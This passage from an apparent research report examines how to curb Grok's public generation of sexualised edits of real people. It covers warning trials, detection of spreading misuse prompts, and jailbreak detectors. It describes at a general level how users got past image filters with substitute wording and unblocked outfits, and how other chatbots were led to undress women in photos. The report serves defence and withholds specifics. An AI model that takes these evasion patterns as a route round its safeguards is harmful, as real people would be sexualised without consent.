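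The trial closest to abusive image requests took place on a men's fitness website that researchers in Australia had set up. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, used it to advertise a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The visitors, probably mostly men aged 18 to 32, didn't know they were in an experiment. The 528 who clicked went either straight to the fake site or to a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Some saw the warning with an animation of a man being arrested.

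Without a warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% after the text-only warning and 38% after the animated version. The difference between the two warnings could be due to chance. The warnings reduced attempts by roughly 30% to 35%, far more than Twitter's prompt reduced offensive replies. But some of the men who clicked "enter" may only have been curious about the site and might not have uploaded a picture.

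About half of the warned men continued past the warning to the site's front page, while nearly all the unwarned men reached it. Of the men who reached the front page, 79% of the warned group tried to enter the site, compared with 64% of the unwarned group. Some of the men who left at the warning would evidently have left at the front page anyway. If X tested a warning on image requests, it should count the pictures that users go on to publish, because counting the users who turn back at the warning would exaggerate its effect.

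Both warnings interrupted the men and threatened legal consequences, so this trial can't show whether the interruption or the threat mattered. In an experiment that began in 2017, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2023, *Effects of automated messages on internet users*) randomly assigned 419 people who clicked on an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography to five groups. Of those who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter, compared with 50% of those warned about police monitoring or criminal law. Warnings about harm interrupted people just as much, but had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. This gives a little support to the idea that people respond to the risk of being identified.

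*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* reports a later trial that complicates this. The trial randomly assigned 474 men to see no warning, a deterrent message or an offer of confidential help. The offers of help put off about as many men as the threats did, according to Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*. A threat may not be necessary if the message makes clear that the behaviour is a serious problem.

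Ó Ciardha and colleagues ran an experiment on Ahmia, a search engine for sites on Tor, a network designed to hide users' identities. Ahmia already blocked searches for child sexual abuse material and showed a page offering help. For 70 days in autumn 2025, it replaced that page with new warnings. On seven of those days, it chose at random among nine messages, one neutral and eight more persuasive. All eight led more people to click through to help than the neutral one did. Messages about harm to children worked best. But the share of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably change.

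The experiment compared new warnings with an old one, never with no warning, so it doesn't show that warnings can't deter anonymous people. The estimate was also imprecise, and was consistent with anything from a fall in banned searches of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth.

### What researchers have tested with AI

The recent experiments that involve AI mostly measured what people thought or intended. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), for example, compared ways for a chatbot to refuse a request. Participants rated a flat refusal worst and disliked one with an explanation somewhat less. Those ratings don't show whether people would give up or look for a workaround after each kind of refusal.

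*Deepfake/Real Harms*, a ten-minute online exercise, targets sexual deepfakes directly. It presents three short scenarios to increase empathy for victims and correct myths, such as the belief that a fake is harmless if everyone knows it is fake. In three experiments with 1,628 participants, the exercise weakened belief in these myths and partly reduced intentions to watch, share or make such images. The effect on intentions to watch was still present between one week and one month later.

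John Twomey, who led the research, argued in University College Cork's *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026) that educating users could help stop the problem at its source. Few people would complete a ten-minute educational exercise before editing a photo. X could instead require it before restoring an account suspended for a first offence, but nobody has tested that approach or whether the exercise changes people's behaviour.

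### Curious users and committed ones

Most of these trials tested ways to stop careless people from doing something they might regret. Some people who call Grok are careless too, and PsyPost reports that many who make sexual deepfakes treat it as a joke. Others want to cause harm. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) analysed requests and online discussions and found that control and power were more fundamental motives than sexual gratification, and that public humiliation was common. A reminder that an edit could humiliate its target would hardly discourage someone who wants to humiliate them.

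The threat of punishment could deter some people from making sexualized deepfakes, but only if they believe it. The interviews in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* suggest that people who make these images largely don't fear consequences. On X, a warning might be more credible to paying subscribers, whose billing details could identify them, than to people with anonymous free accounts.

Suppose a warning stops 40% of requests from curious users but only 5% from committed users. In the sample from Fontana and colleagues, 669 users made one request each, and 170 made more than one, together accounting for over half the requests. If the first group is curious and the second committed, the warning would prevent about 20% of the edits but stop about a third of the users. It would therefore reduce adoption more than the total amount of abuse. This split between curious and committed users is rough because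 the sample missed many requests.

The fading of a warning's effect also matters less for adoption than for repeat use, because a warning that works only once could still stop a user's first abusive request. But it must be new to the user when they make that request. If X showed the warning before every image edit, people would get used to it while making harmless pictures and might click straight through on their first abusive one.

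### Four designs for public image edits

No known trial has tested any of the following designs on a publicly callable model. For three of them, trials of something similar exist.

| Design | Nearest measure in a trial | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation before editing a stranger's photo | Twitter's prompt; an extra click before sharing | 6% fewer offensive replies; 13% less sharing of false tweets |
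| Consent from the person pictured | None | Unknown |
| Private preview before publication | Twitter's prompt, which showed users their drafts | Users cancelled 9% of drafts |
| Answers hidden from onlookers | A filter that hid offensive posts from Nextdoor users | No fall in the amount they wrote |

A confirmation step would be easy to build, since Twitter has already run one for replies. The trials suggest it should include a message, for example that the photo shows a real person and that a sexualised edit may be a crime. But if X can tell that a request is for a sexualised edit of a stranger, it should refuse instead of asking for confirmation. A warning makes more sense when the system is unsure, as with a request to transfer an outfit from one picture to another.

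Requiring consent would leave the decision to the person in the photo instead of relying on the caller's conscience. Asking for consent each time could itself become harassment, because a woman whose photo attracted 50 callers would get 50 notifications. A setting that blocks edits by others unless she turns it off would avoid this. Since users rarely seemed to be asking for sexualised pictures of themselves, a consent rule that worked perfectly would have stopped nearly all the edits that Fontana and colleagues confirmed. In practice, callers could upload a copy of the photo, and X often wouldn't know who was in it, especially if the person was a private individual. Fontana and colleagues' model classed about 23% of targets as private individuals, though its labels for people's public roles were right only about half the time.

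With a private preview, Grok would show the caller the edited picture and publish it only if they confirmed. This would again separate making an image from distributing it, and a user shocked by the result could decide not to publish it. But the preview would also give an abuser the picture, which they could save and post elsewhere. Twitter's prompt did not carry this risk, because it showed users only what they had written themselves. Grok would still need to check the request before making the preview, as Fontana and colleagues recommend for anything it publishes.

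X could also make both requests and answers visible only to the caller, which would leave onlookers nothing to copy. Trials on other networks suggest that hiding content changes what people see more than what they do. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two trials, each with 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. In one, a filter cut users' views of offensive posts by 95%, but those users did not write detectably fewer offensive posts or comments. This result may not apply to Grok, because people can be rude without seeing an example, whereas many Grok users may not know that a request works until they see it succeed.

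In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users whose feeds contained randomly chosen posts saw 27% fewer toxic posts in a month. They were 18% more likely to share each toxic post they saw, so their toxic shares would fall by only about 14%. If misuse prompts followed the same pattern, hiding a quarter of public calls to the model would reduce copying by less than a quarter.

Hiding the answers would also affect the callers. Someone who wants to humiliate a woman in front of her followers would lose the audience unless they posted the picture themselves. But someone who only wants the picture, and has not asked for it for fear of being seen, would have less reason to hold back.

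## How early a spreading prompt can be detected

A limit that tightens during a surge works only if X notices the surge in time. No known study has tested early detection on a publicly callable model, but separate studies of reshared photos, hashtags and jailbreaks have tested most parts of the task.

### From similar requests to an alarm

X would first group near-identical requests, such as all those that ask Grok to put the person in a photo into a certain outfit. It would count the calls in each group every hour and compare the count with the group's normal level. An abnormal rise would trigger an alert, and someone would check whether a sample of the pictures was harmful. If so, X would block or slow requests of that kind, then watch for variants.

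Suppose a group normally gets four calls an hour and X sets the alarm at 12. If calls arrive independently, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution and reaches 12 or more by chance in about 0.09% of hours. Now suppose users start copying a misuse prompt in this group, and calls double every six hours. The rate reaches 12 an hour after about 9.5 hours. If X then needs 12 hours to respond, calls double twice more, to 48 an hour.

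By that point, users have made about 380 calls, more than 300 of them after the alarm. If X had responded within an hour, the total would have been about 80. Responding faster therefore matters more here than raising the alarm earlier.

A 0.09% chance of a false alarm is small for one group, but X would have to watch many. With 1,000 groups, it would get about 22 false alarms a day. The table shows the effect of changing the alarm threshold.

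| Alarm level (calls an hour) | Hours until the rate reaches it | Rate after a 12-hour response | False alarms a day in 1,000 groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7.9 | 40 | 195 |
| 12 | 9.5 | 48 | 22 |
| 15 | 11.4 | 60 | 0.5 |

Waiting two more hours would remove nearly all the chance alarms if calls were independent, but real calls are not. One popular photo can attract dozens of similar requests in an hour, and a harmless craze like the toaster in a bikini grows just as a harmful one does. Most false alarms would probably come from such bursts, and a higher threshold wouldn't remove them.

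Someone therefore has to look at the pictures. If 41% of a group's pictures are abusive, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly include several. If only 3% are, more than half of such samples will include none, so this check could miss abuse in a large group of mostly harmless pictures.

The time available depends on how the prompt spreads. If the number of calls grows by half every 12 hours, the alarm goes off after about 32 hours, and the rate reaches only 18 by the end of a 12-hour response. If a celebrity's post brings in 1,000 requesters within an hour, the alarm goes off almost at once but still too late to stop most of them. X could save time by deciding on a first step in advance, such as holding back answers to that group until someone has checked a sample.

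Complaints from victims could raise an alarm before any count looked unusual, but only if X acted on them. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks. It promptly removed images they reported for breach of copyright.

### Finding the groups

The worked example assumes that X has already sorted its calls into sensible groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this for conversations with its model, Claude. A model summarises each conversation, and software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar lists. The software then groups summaries with similar lists, and a model gives each group a title. Analysts see the groups on a map, which they can colour by growth rate.

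In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. It has also uncovered misuse that nobody could have recognised from one conversation, including a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Mei and colleagues counted 13,000 Grok replies an hour in autumn 2025. At that volume and price, running Clio on every reply would cost roughly $150 a day, and more if it also summarised photos.

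Clio discards small groups of chats to protect privacy, which can delay detection. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum group size. In the worked example, users make their fiftieth call in under eight hours, before the alarm would have gone off, so this cutoff would not delay detection. But if X analysed only one call in 100, it would need about 5,000 calls to see 50, which would take about 43 hours. X could probably use a much lower cutoff for public calls, since anyone can already read them.

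Grouping requests by meaning also helps when they come in several languages. The Centre for Information Resilience traced some of the 20 most active accounts in its January sample to Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil, so a system that matched only English phrases would probably have missed part of the wave. Counting each language separately also delays the alarm. Suppose the four calls an hour are split evenly across four languages. To keep chance alarms about as rare in each group, X would have to set the threshold at six calls an hour, and the rate in each language would take 15.5 hours to reach it instead of 9.5. By then the total would be 24 calls an hour. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio remains accurate across languages, at least on artificial conversations.

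### Predicting which prompts will take off

An alarm shows that a prompt has started to spread, but most things that start to spread soon stop. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) tested how well a model could predict which Facebook photos would keep spreading. It used 150,572 public photos that people had uploaded in June 2013 and others had reshared at least five times. The model used the first five reshares to predict whether a photo would reach ten, and it was right 79.5% of the time. Half of the photos reached ten, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

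The speed at which a photo spread was the best predictor. A model that used only the timing of reshares and views was right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for one that used only the picture and caption. Predictions were more accurate for photos from pages, which belong to celebrities, companies and other public figures (over 80%), than for photos from ordinary users (just under 70%). A misuse prompt that ordinary users copy from each other is more like the photos from ordinary users, whose spread was harder to predict.

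Predicting one doubling is also much easier than predicting a wave. In the Facebook data, about half of the photos that reached any given size later doubled it. Growing from five reshares to about 5,000 takes ten doublings, so only around one photo in 1,000 would get that far. Suppose misuse prompts behave the same way, and a detector flags 80% of the prompts that will become waves and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 prompts with five users each, it would flag about 200, and probably no more than one or two of those would become waves.

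Spread across different communities is another early sign. Weng, Menczer and Ahn (2013), in *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks*, studied new hashtags on Twitter in the spring of 2012. They divided users into communities based on mutual follows, then looked at the first 50 tweets with each hashtag. Hashtags that soon appeared in many communities tended to become popular, while those that stayed within one or two usually remained small.

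A model that used this information to pick out the 10% of hashtags with the most users was about seven times as precise as random guessing and over three times as precise as a model without it. Random guesses would be right 10% of the time, so about 70% of the model's picks must have been correct. It found a little under half of the hashtags in the top 10%.

Fifty tweets is later than it sounds, because Weng and colleagues had only a 10% sample of Twitter, so those 50 represent about 500. In the worked example, users would take about a day to make 500 calls. *Early Warning Analysis for Social Diffusion Events* (2012) predicted which memes on blogs would succeed with 84% accuracy after 12 hours, 92% after a day and 94% after two days. At each point, the most useful predictor was the number of blog communities a meme had reached.

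X could apply the same idea by checking whether the people making a new kind of request belong to one circle or to many unconnected ones. This could distinguish a prompt that is starting to spread more widely from one that a single group is using heavily. X shouldn't act only on prompts that spread, though, because a prompt that never leaves one community can still harm a lot of people.

### What stays unpredictable

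Some of these results probably overstate how accurate the models would be in practice. The Facebook and hashtag studies both trained and tested their models on cascades from the same few weeks, whereas a working system has to predict later cascades from earlier ones. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these two ways of testing on seven models. On citations between physics papers, the model that did best in same-period tests made errors two and a half times as large when tested on a later period, and it no longer ranked first. The size of the problem varied between datasets. On Twitter, only about 16% of the users who were active in either of two consecutive periods were active in both, so a model that had learned which users mattered in one period would soon be out of date.

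Prediction is much less accurate before a cascade starts. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million tweets to predict how often people would retweet links, based only on facts known in advance. Their best model explained 48% of the variation. The content of the link explained less than 5%, while the past success of the person posting it explained almost as much as all the information combined. X is therefore unlikely to be able to predict whether a new misuse prompt will spread from its wording, but it could watch more closely when someone with a large audience uses one.

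Part of the remaining uncertainty is luck, which more data wouldn't remove. On Facebook, people often uploaded the same photo many times, and typically one copy spread widely while the rest hardly spread. After seeing the early reshares of ten copies, Cheng and colleagues could pick about half the time which one would spread most. The copies all showed the same photo, so the prediction relied on which one was already spreading faster.

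Broadcasts make a prompt's spread even harder to predict. *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter* found that early speed was a good predictor of person-to-person retweeting, but warned that this might not apply to memes that need a broadcast to take off. The first 50 uses of a prompt, for example, can't show whether Musk will post about it the next day.

A prompt that people copy only after seeing several others use it may also spread with little warning. *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions* (2026) describes viral memes as growing slowly until they reach critical mass, then suddenly accelerating. It reports that early behaviour can still help predict this acceleration, but an alarm based only on growth rate would not go off for most of the slow period.

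### Keeping a detector up to date

Once X has found a misuse prompt, it needs a detector that keeps recognising the prompt as users change it. *JailbreaksOverTime* tested this kind of detection on about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from dated posts on forums and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 were simulated uses, ten a day, about half by novices choosing popular prompts and half by experienced users choosing prompts that were gaining popularity.

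A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first but 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then had a detector label new prompts itself, add them to its training data as if the labels were correct, and retrain every week. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, this reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, and having people label every prompt did no better.

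Self-training worked because jailbreaks changed slowly and the detector started with a month of human labels. A detector that is inaccurate at the start will keep training on its own mistakes. With only a week of labels, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, even when it could wrongly flag three times as many harmless prompts, while one that kept receiving human labels missed 0.2%.

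The low error rates also reflect how the researchers built the test. The 3,000 simulated uses came from just 76 distinct jailbreaks, so the popular ones appeared many times. They also assumed that nobody was deliberately trying to evade the detector. When they tried two kinds of computer-generated attack that were unlike anything in its training data, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers.

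For new attacks of this kind, the researchers built a second system that ignores style and tests what a prompt does. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the jailbreak from the harmful question and tries it with ten other questions, each about a different type of harm. If the answers contain at least five of these types of harm, the system classifies the jailbreak as reusable. It caught 51% and 79% of the computer-generated attacks that the first detector had mostly missed.

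X could do something similar with image edits. If a request produced a sexualised picture, X could privately run the same instruction on AI-generated photos of adults who don't exist. If the instruction, however it was worded, sexualised most of them, other users could copy it and apply it to anyone.

### Blocking a whole class from one example

A detector that needs hundreds of examples will be late to catch a spreading prompt. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defence could learn from one example. They gave each defence one successful example of each of six jailbreaking methods. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, aimed at different harmful goals, and the defence trained on those.

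The best defence was a filter model retrained on the imitations. It cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of altered versions it had never seen by 93.6%, while barely increasing refusals of harmless prompts. Another defence had a model write text-matching rules, which is essentially phrase blocking. These rules cut the success rate of attacks like the examples more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect against the altered versions than the filter did.

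This is encouraging for X, because a response in hours rather than days would catch most of the growth in the worked example. But the researchers designed the altered versions themselves, using misspellings, translation and different codes, among other tricks. Thousands of users who can all see which attempts fail might find variants that the imitations don't cover. The experiment also assumed that the company could recognise a harmful answer after the model had given it, which is fairly easy with jailbreaks but often a matter of judgement with pictures of real people.

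If X had used Fontana and colleagues' model to block pictures in the 2026 sample, it would have stopped about three harmless pictures for every four abusive ones. The three researchers who checked a smaller set also sometimes disagreed about whether the person in the picture was real or whether the edit had made the picture more intimate.

The number of mistakes depends on what X checks. At 13,000 replies an hour, a filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of them would stop about 310 harmless replies a day, and one that wrongly blocked 1% would stop about 3,100. If X applied the 1% filter only to pictures, which made up 2.5% of conversations in early 2026, it would stop fewer than 80. Errors would fall further if X used a check that needs little compute to choose which calls get one that needs more, as long as the first check didn't miss much abuse.

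### Phrases or pictures

The Centre for Information Resilience argues that X could quickly stem the abuse by blocking key phrases. It says the repeated language in its sample served no purpose except to undress or degrade people, so a block would hardly affect anyone else. It expects users to look for ways round the block, but thinks X could keep up by monitoring them.

Phrase blocking is more effective when people copy prompts, because one rule stops everyone who pastes the same sentence. The rule can take effect within minutes. People who can only copy prompts may give up, at least until someone shows them a new wording.

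The Centre for Information Resilience also argues that simple safeguards work, citing far less visible abuse of other image generators that have them, including ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people mostly use those tools in private, where abuse is less visible whatever the safeguards. WIRED also found in December 2025 that users had got both Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to undress women in photos.

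By contrast, Fontana and colleagues argue that moderation aimed at explicit words or nudity would miss much of the abuse they found, because the harm often lies in the combination of the photo, the requested edit and the result. A request to open the top buttons of a shirt could come from a fashion photographer, and a request to transfer an outfit may contain no words to block. Abuse can also build up through several small edits that each seem acceptable.

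However, their sample can't show how much a phrase block would have stopped in January, because any wording that X was already blocking successfully would be missing from it. Unsurprisingly, the remaining abuse was the kind that phrase blocks miss.

Phrase blocking seems useful as an emergency measure but poor as the main defence. It can slow a copied prompt during the first hours, while X retrains a filter that looks at the original photo, the request and the result together. After that, X has to rely mainly on the retrained filter, because it can recognise the same edit requested in new words or another language. Repeated wording would still help detection, since a sudden run of identical requests is a reason to check the pictures even if the words are innocent.

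### What a block teaches

Onlookers can learn what Grok blocks by comparing the requests it refuses with those it grants. Nobody has measured how many of the users who replaced blocked terms in January learned the substitutes this way, or how many worked them out alone.

X can limit what it reveals about its filter. A refusal that quotes the forbidden word encourages people to try another, so Grok could say only that it doesn't sexualise real people. Grok could also not reply at all. In autumn 2025, it did not reply to more than a third of the posts that tagged it, so users would find it hard to tell a block from an ordinary failure. But silence would also confuse people who make harmless requests, as an unexplained rate limit would.

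Blocking by result reduces the problem, because users can't get past a filter that checks the finished picture just by finding the right word. They can still look for pictures it misses, and after 14 January they found that some outfits got through. X would therefore need to keep sampling pictures from neighbouring groups after every block. A rise in requests for leotards just after a block on bikinis should count as a warning, even if the number is still well below the level that usually triggers an alarm.

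Researchers and journalists also risk showing abusers what works when they report which requests got through. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their list of request types, so they published only broad categories and no raw conversations or generated images. The Centre for Information Resilience told X directly about the workarounds it had found and left the details out of its article. Users were still using those workarounds when the article came out.
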